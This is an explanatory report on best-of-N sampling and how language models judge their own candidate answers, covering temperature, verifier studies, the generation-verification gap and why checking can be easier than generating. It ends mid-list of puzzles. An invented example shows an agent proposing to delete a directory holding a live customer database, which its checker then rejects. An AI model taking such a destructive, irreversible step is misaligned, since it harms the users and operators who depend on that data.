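# Using a language model to check its own proposals: why judging can be easier than generating, and how selection lowers error rates

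## The method: propose several candidates, judge them, keep one

A large language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. People use these models to answer questions, write software, and act as agents, where the model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Much of the output is good, but some of it is badly wrong. One way to get fewer wrong outputs without changing the model is to ask it for several answers, ask it to rate each one in separate requests, and use only the one it rates highest. Researchers usually call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers.

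A *candidate* is a complete answer or a proposed next step. The *generator* is the model that produces candidates. The *checker* judges them, and it may be the same model with a different prompt, a second model, or an ordinary program. Papers mostly call it a "verifier".

Methods that propose possible solutions and try each one are called generate-and-test, and they are older than language models. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes sampling many answers from a language model and picking the best as an instance of generate-and-test. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a checker to score solutions to grade-school math problems. They drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score, which improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model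 size would have.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Best-of-N helps only if the N answers differ, which they usually do because a model's output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The model then computes new scores with that token added to the text, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

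Temperature controls how much chance affects which token the software picks. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a formula in which the software divides every token's score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. A low temperature increases the differences between scores, so the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, while a high temperature shrinks the differences, so it picks unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0 the software always picks the top-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same answer.

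Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He for Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about Richard Feynman and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 outputs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The outputs differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

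That accidental variation is too slight to rely on, so candidates normally come from a temperature above zero. Cobbe and colleagues used 0 when the model had a single guess and 0.7 when it had 100, because those values gave the best results. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affected success on individual questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four models. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. On some questions the peak was at temperature 0, where the model's default answer was right and randomness only did harm. On the rest, drawing several candidates can help, because the default answer would be wrong however often it was repeated, while some positive temperature produced right answers part of the time.

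Users cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list it among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that GPT-5.4 accepts it only when reasoning effort is set to "none". When they can't set it, users who want varied candidates must rely on the provider's built-in randomness or reword the prompt between samples.

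### One pass through the loop

The following example is invented. An agent looks after a server whose disk is almost full, and its instruction is to free 50 gigabytes. The software around the model sends it a listing of the disk and of the running services, asks for the next step, and repeats the request five times. The model proposes:

1. Delete compressed log files more than ninety days old (12 GB).
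2. Clear the package manager's download cache (6 GB).
3. Delete the largest directory on the disk (210 GB).
4. Remove container images that no running service uses (35 GB).
5. Move last year's backups to the storage server (60 GB).

Deleting the largest directory would satisfy the request to "free some space", but it would also delete the live customer database, whose files are in that directory.

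The software now opens a new request for each proposal, containing the same listing, that one proposed step, and a question such as "Is this step wise, and what happens if it runs?" When asked about deleting the largest directory, the model replies that a running database service keeps its files there and that nobody could undo the deletion, so it rejects the step. It accepts the other four and rates moving the backups highest, because that step frees enough space and is reversible. The software carries out only that step, adds the result to the record, and requests the next step if the task needs one.

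The listing already showed the deciding fact, that the database service was using the directory, but little in the first request prompted the model to mention it. OpenAI's guide similarly lists irreversible or high-impact actions among the cases where GPT-5.4 benefits from an explicit instruction to verify before executing.

Zhao and colleagues ran essentially this loop on exam questions, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to both generate and check answers. For each question, they generated 200 candidates, collected 50 separate yes-or-no verdicts on each, and kept the one with the highest average. When the top candidates had nearly equal averages, they used head-to-head comparisons to choose between them.

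### Why a model can reject its own proposal

A model can propose a step and then reject it because its output depends on the text in its prompt, and the generator and checker have different prompts. The generator's prompt contains a request for a way to free space, and the command does not exist yet. The checker's prompt contains the full command and a request to find what is wrong with it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When the models checked these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could often recognise that claims they had written to defend an early error were false.

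The checker can also reject an answer that the generator got right. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7+8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. A selection loop using that verdict would have discarded a correct answer. Across their tasks, GPT-4's verdicts matched its own answers about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These models are old, and current ones get 7+8 right, but when the generator and checker disagree, either can still be wrong.

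The evidence that the second request needs a fresh session is fairly modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session containing only the finished text scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how few false alarms it raises. A single review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%, too close to tell apart. A second review in that same session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the fresh one, although the language of the reviews also differed between those two conditions. The clearer finding is that a second review in the same session does not help. Under every condition, the model missed more than two thirds of the planted errors.

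### What the checker judges, and what can serve as a checker

A checker can wait for a complete answer or judge each step as it comes. Cobbe and colleagues built one checker that scored only the finished solution and another that gave a score after every token, and the token-by-token version ended up more accurate. For a mathematics problem, the choice affects only performance, because a wrong solution does no damage until somebody uses it. The choice matters much more for the agent with the full disk, because a checker that waits for the finished task can judge it only after the agent has deleted the database.

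Selection also differs from revision, in which the model takes a single answer, looks for faults and rewrites it. Revision requires the model both to notice an error and to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measures these two abilities separately. On MalAlgoQA, a question set with definite right answers, five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they clearly had some ability to tell which were wrong. Yet revision hardly changed their accuracy, because they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. Selection needs only the ability to notice errors, provided that a better candidate is already in the pool. Models can lack that ability too. On film reviews, where they had to give a subjective rating, they revised wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

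Some checkers don't use a model. Unit tests run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct output, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let an open model attempt real software faults from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark that uses each project's own tests to decide whether a fix works. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. Tests can miss things, but their results don't depend on how well written a fix is. Most tasks have no such tool. For example, nobody can safely test a proposal to delete a live database by carrying it out. In such cases a model has to judge the proposal, and that model can be either prompted or specially trained (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design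 for Test-time Scaling*).

### Counting the errors

A few rates describe how well this kind of loop performs. In a hypothetical example, a model proposes five candidates for each of 100 tasks, and a checker accepts or rejects each candidate.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong candidates | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Single-draw accuracy* is the probability that one candidate, taken without checking, is correct, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, here 270 out of 300, or 90%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The labels vary from paper to paper. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report a "true negative rate", which is one minus the false acceptance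 rate. Zhao and colleagues use "false positive" for a correct answer that the checker marks as wrong, the reverse of normal usage.

The other two rates count tasks, so the table alone does not give them. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. Say that this holds for 90 of the 100 tasks. The *effective failure rate* is the share of tasks on which the answer finally submitted is wrong or missing. If the loop submits a right answer on 82 tasks, a wrong one on 14, and nothing on 4 because the checker rejected all five candidates, the effective failure rate is 18%. Without the loop it would have been 40%. (A missing answer counts as a failure here, though for the agent with the full disk, doing nothing would be a far cheaper failure than deleting the database.)

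Coverage is 90% rather than about 99% because tasks differ in difficulty. The 60% success rate for a single attempt is an average over tasks that the model nearly always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, where five attempts are no better than one. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance p of succeeding, N attempts would all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for five attempts with p at 60%.

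### Does a good candidate appear, and does the checker pick it?

The method's success depends on those two questions, which Brown and colleagues call coverage and precision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that extra candidates in best-of-N improve the final answers only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

Zhao and colleagues tested the loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 15 questions of a 2024 paper from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. With a single answer per question, the model got one question right. With 200 candidates per question, at least one candidate was right for 11 of the questions, and the loop picked a right one for 8. Of the seven failures, four had no right candidate to pick and three were bad picks. This is one run on 15 questions, so the exact split means little. On one question,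 only one of the 200 candidates was right, and a majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer that 124 others shared. The checker gave the right candidate an average score of 98% and none of the 124 more than 36%.

Researchers can also study selection on its own. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gave every selection method the same four answers to each problem, so that no method could do better just by getting luckier answers to choose from. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial checkers that reject roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the wrong candidates, and one that accepts everything, which amounts to having no checker.

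Generating a correct answer is sometimes easier than selecting it. Brown and colleagues used a small Llama model to generate answers to a set of mathematics problems. When they raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then used majority voting and trained scoring models to choose the final answer. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly, so selection still failed on more than half the problems.

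## Why judging an idea can be easier than producing one

Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows that judging is not always easier than generating. Still, there are good reasons to expect it to be easier on many problems. These reasons come from the theory of computation, statistics, the way deductions fit together and the way models learn facts, and each holds for only some kinds of problem.

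### Finding a solution and checking one

To solve a sudoku, a person fills the blanks in a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Checking a filled-in grid means looking through 27 groups of nine digits. Finding the right grid takes much more work. With 50 blanks, there are 9^50 (about 5 × 10^47) ways to fill them, and only one is correct in a proper puzzle. The rules let a solver discard most of those combinations without trying them, but hard puzzles still force guesses, and a wrong guess may become apparent only many digits later. The task is harder still for a language model that writes the grid straight out, because it commits to each digit before it can check whether the rest will fit.

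*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses sudoku to explain P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A laptop can solve an ordinary sudoku in an instant, but that doesn't settle the question, which is about how the work grows as the grids get larger.

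Every problem in P is also in NP, but as of late November 2026 it was still unknown whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, which would mean that some problems really are much harder to solve than to check. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes generation as "provably harder" than checking for many problems of this kind, but this has not been proved.

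NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, that would show only that checking is easier than finding for some of those problems. Many problems seem to lie outside NP, such as counting the solutions to a sudoku grid with so few digits filled in that it has many. There is no known quick way to confirm an answer such as 4,217,006, and the obvious method is to count all the solutions again.

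Even when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, a language model may not do that work. Checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes of a completed sudoku will catch any error, but a model can reply that the grid looks right without checking them all.

### Avoiding every wrong answer, or judging one

Judging can also be easier than generating for a statistical reason that does not depend on search. A generator has to avoid all the wrong answers to a question, while a checker has to classify only the answer it is given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants.

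The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training texts come from a probability distribution p that produces only valid texts. The trained model's *generation error rate* is the probability that it produces a text in E.

Kalai and colleagues then set up an imaginary exam. Half the time the examiner presents a valid text drawn from p, and half the time an error picked at random from E, with every error equally likely. The question is always "Is this valid?" A simple classifier takes the exam. It looks up the probability that the model would produce that text, and answers "yes" if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. The *misclassification rate* is how often this classifier is wrong. The theorem says that

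generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often p does. If the figures were 70% and 75%, δ would be 0.05. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small in a base model, because otherwise training could improve the model's fit just by scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down.

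For a model that answers prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. The threshold becomes one divided by that smallest number.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **It accepts an error.** The exam presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts that error, the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as the exam presents them.
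- **It rejects a valid text.** Valid texts make up half the exam, so doubling the rate of this mistake gives the share of p's texts that fall at or below the threshold. The model produces texts in that region equally often, give or take δ. Few of them can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts there and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

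Suppose that people ask a model equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, and that it must answer with a date. Each question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The model's training text included the birthdays of 80 of these people and never mentioned the other 20. The model always gives the right date for the 80 and guesses each date with probability 1/365 for the rest.

The threshold is 1/364. The classifier makes no mistakes about the 80. For the 20, every date's probability falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong whenever the exam presents the true date, which is half the time. Its overall misclassification rate is therefore half of 20%, or 10%. Here δ is zero, because the model and p both give above-threshold answers 80% of the time. By the theorem, the generation error rate is at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is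 19.9%, since a blind guess is occasionally right.

In practice nobody can count the facts that a model never saw, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share from the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts corrections for sample size and for "I don't know" answers, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples.

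Most of the factor of two in the theorem comes from the difference between the two tests, so the theorem does not prove that models judge twice as well as they generate. Somebody who knows nothing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong and nearly all of the birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for multiple-choice questions with one right answer, in which the factor is 2 × (1 − 1/C) for C options. With two options the factor falls to 1, and the advantage disappears. In the birthday example, the model makes both kinds of error because it has no information about 20 people, so asking it to check its guesses would not help.

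The classifier also differs from the checker in a selection loop. It uses the model's output probabilities, while the checker's verdict is the model's reply to a judging prompt. The theorem doesn't cover that reply, which could be more or less accurate than the probabilities. The exam also uses randomly chosen errors, while the checker in a selection loop has to judge errors that the model itself produced. If a model often makes a particular mistake, that mistake has a high probability, and this classifier would accept it. So the theorem explains why a model that cannot tell valid answers from errors will also generate errors, but it does not establish that the model can catch those errors afterwards.

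### Building a chain of deductions and following one

Each statement in a proof follows from earlier ones. At every step, the writer has to choose among many valid deductions, most of which don't help prove the result. With ten plausible deductions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible chains. Someone reading the finished proof only has to check that each of its 20 deductions follows, and doesn't need to know why the writer chose it.

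The architecture of language models may also make judging easier than generating. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of processing layers. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that transformers with few layers can often do verification, while long-range planning and generation are computationally harder. The paper uses this claim to motivate a training method and does not test it. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model checking a finished chain of reasoning can examine all the steps together, while a model generating the chain must settle each step before writing the next.

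In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical objects in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians had been stuck on the problem for decades, but an expert could check the proof in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The original proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford cut it to five. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman remarked that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests that P and NP differ. The case is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the model found a proof that had eluded people for decades, which shows that how much harder it is to find a proof than to check one depends partly on who is looking.

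Checking a chain of deductions must also include checking that it leads to the right conclusion. When OpenAI released proofs for 372 open problems that month, 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, the proof-checking language. Lean can guarantee that every deduction in a proof is valid even if the proof is of the wrong theorem. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

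To check a proof, a reader also has to be able to follow its steps. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI-generated proof of a problem that the writer, a mathematical researcher, had once tried and failed to solve. The writer struggled to see the idea behind the proof or keep all its notation in mind. Repeated checks with AI found no fault and the proof was probably correct, but the writer still decided that it would be easier to prove the result independently than to check the proof. Even readable proofs take time to check, and the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that results could arrive faster than people can review them, as reported in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

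### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

Psychologists distinguish recognition, such as picking a name from a list, from recall, such as producing the name unaided. Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar difference in language models. Outsiders cannot tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subject areas. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They expressed each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. The models came from four families and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

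The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing half of a fact, and separately to judge whether answers were right or wrong. They asked both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model could not do well by agreeing with everything.

All eight models learned to judge the invented facts before they learned to produce them. Early in training, a model could judge well above chance while hardly ever producing the right answer. Both abilities improved with more training and the gap usually closed, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. When the models were then trained on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

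A likely explanation is that judging can succeed with a weaker memory. A faint association between "Hoibalbali" and "Axzazari" may be enough for the model to answer "true". To produce the name, the model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, several times in a row.

A faint association can also mislead a checker. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position if it had held that position in a nearby week. A checker with this weakness would accept a candidate that used to be true.

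The researchers also asked commercial models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, the model had to give the value in one question and, in two others, judge whether the true value and an altered one were correct. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' averages over the three subjects, with the models at low reasoning effort. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, gives the judging score of a hypothetical model that knows only the facts it can produce and guesses at random on the rest.

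| Model | Produces the right value | Judges correctly | Knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Every model scored much higher at judging than at producing, but random guessing would score 50% at judging and close to nothing at producing. For five of the six models, the judging score is within two points of what a model would get by judging correctly the facts it can recall and guessing on the rest. These averages therefore give little sign that the models recognise facts they cannot recall.

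The averages mix facts that appeared often in the models' training data with facts that hardly appeared, and the training experiment suggests that the gap occurs for facts in between. NBA games from around 2013 seem to be such a case. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Its average accuracy at judging was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half the scores and guessed on the rest.

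Davidson and colleagues apply this to two people who disagree about the score of a game, one of whom is right. If the model judges each person's score separately, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. This makes the model a useful checker if somebody has already proposed the right score. It might do worse on its own wrong guesses, because the researchers made the wrong scores in their test by randomly changing the true ones by up to ten points.

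Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much. The model still produced 45% of the values across the three subjects. It accepted more of the true values (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the altered ones (61%, down from 64%), so much of the change was a greater tendency to accept values, whether true or altered.

### Where judging is no easier, or is harder

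If a model never learned a fact, it can neither produce it nor check it. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the lottery numbers came closest to this case. Some models sensibly declined to give the winning numbers for a draw, but none of them declined to judge a set of numbers. In one response about a 2002 draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in prompts like this usually match the records. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably a made-up test. Neither verdict was based on knowledge of the draw, but a selection loop would have used both as if they were informative.

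Encryption can have the same effect even when no fact is missing from memory. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that has to decrypt a message without the key. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can tell the right decryption from a wrong one, so a checker does no better than chance and a generator is almost always wrong. Guessing a password is different because each guess can be tested quickly by trying to log in.

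Judging can also be harder than producing. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, since it can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

A selection loop, though, only has to judge the few programs it is given, not every possible program, and it can reject any it cannot follow and ask for a simpler one. The halting problem matters here only if a generator can easily write a particular program that a checker cannot easily assess. Such programs do exist, because someone can hide a flaw in code so that it appears certain to stop but actually runs forever. A checker that is fooled will not send it back. The usual answer is that most people can see the flaw quickly once another reviewer points it out. That works only if some reviewer finds the flaw, and whether one will is part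 of the dispute over how far people can evaluate the work of more capable AI systems.

If a question has one right answer, checking a candidate need never be much harder than answering the question, because the checker can work out the answer itself and compare the two. This method fails when there are many acceptable answers. For example, writing a program that stops doesn't help a checker tell whether someone else's program stops. The generator can also keep to simple cases it understands, while the checker has to judge whatever it is given. This is why programmers often find it easier to write their own code than to review a colleague's.

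Some choices have no written criterion. If somebody wants the refrigerator that will suit them best over the next ten years, no procedure can check a proposed answer, because nobody has specified what "best" means in enough detail. If somebody did write a formula that scored refrigerators, they could find the best one in a shop by scoring each of them, so choosing would be barely harder than checking. Checking is much easier than finding an answer when there is a clear test and too many possibilities to try them all.

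Many of the steps an agent might take resemble the refrigerator example more than the sudoku, because there is no complete written criterion for whether a step is wise. A checker can still reject a proposal to delete a live database, because that fails by almost any standard. It has much less basis for ranking two harmless ways of freeing the same disk space.

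## How well models recognise their own bad answers

In theory, judging should often be easier than generating, but whether a particular model judges its own answers well has to be tested. The first tests were informal and used models that are now obsolete. In one, a person asked GPT-3 for three ice cream shop taglines and then had it rate each one out of ten several times. Every rating was a 6 or a 7. When asked to pick the best, GPT-3 chose "A scoop of happiness" on one attempt and "The best ice cream in town!" on the next.

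In March 2023 another tester asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude for a poem that did not rhyme, and all three poems rhymed. When the tester asked each model whether its poem met the assignment, only GPT-4 answered no. GPT-4 also recognised that it had multiplied two five-digit numbers wrongly, but its correction was wrong too.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in larger models, and they improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one. Later experiments took up the question this work raised and tried to measure how much accuracy a model gains by judging its own output.

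### Defining the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the term *generation-verification gap* for the accuracy gained by filtering a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question 128 times and gets it right 32 times, or 25% of the time. If a checker keeps 24 of the right answers and 24 of the 96 wrong ones, half of the remaining 48 are right. Filtering has raised accuracy from 25% to 50%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

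In symbols, for a generator f and a checker g,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average accuracy of the generator's answers. J(f[w]) is their weighted average accuracy, where each answer's weight w depends on the checker's score. A simple filter gives a weight of 1 to answers the checker keeps and 0 to the rest.

With a filter, the gap is positive on a question only if the checker keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In the example, the checker kept 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. A checker that kept half of each would leave accuracy at 25%, and one that kept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones would lower it.

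The absolute gap is a poor way to compare models of different strength. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

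In the example, the relative gap is 25/75, or one third. Both measures describe the average quality of the answers that pass the filter, so the gain from best-of-N can differ.

### What filtering gains

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models because further training as an assistant might have confused the comparison. Each model answered each question 128 times at temperature 0.7, then judged each answer. They collected only one judgment per answer to save computation, although a single judgment is noisy. In one method, they used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model explained its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10. They also ran a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

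On two sets of mathematics problems, almost no way of judging answers helped the smallest models, even though some of their answers were right. These models included two Qwen models with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion. A breakdown of the Qwen-2 results shows at least one exception, where the half-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points when the filter used the probability of "Correct".

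Larger models gained more reliably, but the gains were still small. In the same breakdown, Qwen-2 72B (72 billion parameters) gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points depending on the judging method, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three checks. One reason may be that the models judged too leniently. When they scored answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

With some ways of judging, including the reasoned score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, an amount that differs between model families. The absolute gap followed no such trend. Stronger models removed a larger share of their errors but had fewer to remove.

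The researchers then had one model check another's answers. When the other model stayed the same, the gap was larger with a more capable checker and smaller with a more capable generator. They attributed the smaller gap to stronger models making mistakes that are harder to detect.

#### Trivia and sudoku

Judging barely improved accuracy on 3,610 trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering added less than a third of a percentage point. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point. This is compatible with the finding of Davidson and colleagues that models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it, because those researchers supplied the right answers. A model that filters its own answers has only its own guesses to work with, and if it misremembers a name when answering, it is likely to accept the same name when judging.

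Sudoku should be the opposite case, because checking a grid doesn't require remembering anything. Song and colleagues used 288 4×4 puzzles, each with one solution and only twelve groups of digits to check.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 |

On sudoku, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy, to about 26%, a far bigger gain than on the mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B also gained, but the smaller models did not, even though checking a sudoku is simple. The ability therefore seems to appear somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters in these families. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen many worked checks of arithmetic in training but hardly any of sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the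 results and did not test it.

### Choosing among its own answers

Best-of-N requires a model to choose one answer, whereas filtering lets it keep many. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested how well models make that choice. They sampled several answers from each of 14 models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini up to GPT-4-turbo, and scored one at random to measure single-draw accuracy. Then they showed each model its own answers, asked it to pick the best, and scored that one. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions.

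In all but two of the comparisons, letting a model choose among its own answers was not significantly better than picking one at random. Sometimes it was much worse. On trivia, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 37.1% with random picks to 20.2% with its own choices. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia, which gained only 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing than at generating. That is hard to dispute for the weaker models, but the evidence for the stronger ones leans the other way. The four strongest (two versions of LLaMA-3 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) did better by choosing in 14 of 15 comparisons. Each gain was small, and most could individually be due to chance, but chance would rarely produce so many.

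Some of the models also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo was already right on 93.6% of the mathematics problems, and choosing raised that to 94.3%. The study does not report coverage, so it is unclear whether the models overlooked right answers or had none to choose from.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the wrong candidates with more obviously wrong ones. For trivia they used correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided the model's wrong answers by 100. Choosing then became clearly better than generating on trivia, and it improved on mathematics for every model they tried. The models could reject obviously wrong answers but struggled with their own plausible mistakes, which are the ones a selection loop has to catch.

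Jiang and colleagues also suspected that training models to continue text teaches them to generate at the expense of judging. Two Flan models, which learned largely by filling in missing passages, gained 4 to 6 points on the trivia and misconception questions by choosing among their own answers. These models also differ from the others in their training data, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

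### When the checker rejects good plans

Checking achieves little if the model accepts too many wrong answers, and it can make results worse if the model rejects too many correct ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 check its own solutions. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged in a separate request whether it was correct. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, the next prompt included every earlier attempt and the criticisms. This repeated until GPT-4 accepted a solution or ran out of rounds.

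They used 100 instances of each of four puzzles:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network, with a limited number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of problem with misleading names for the actions.

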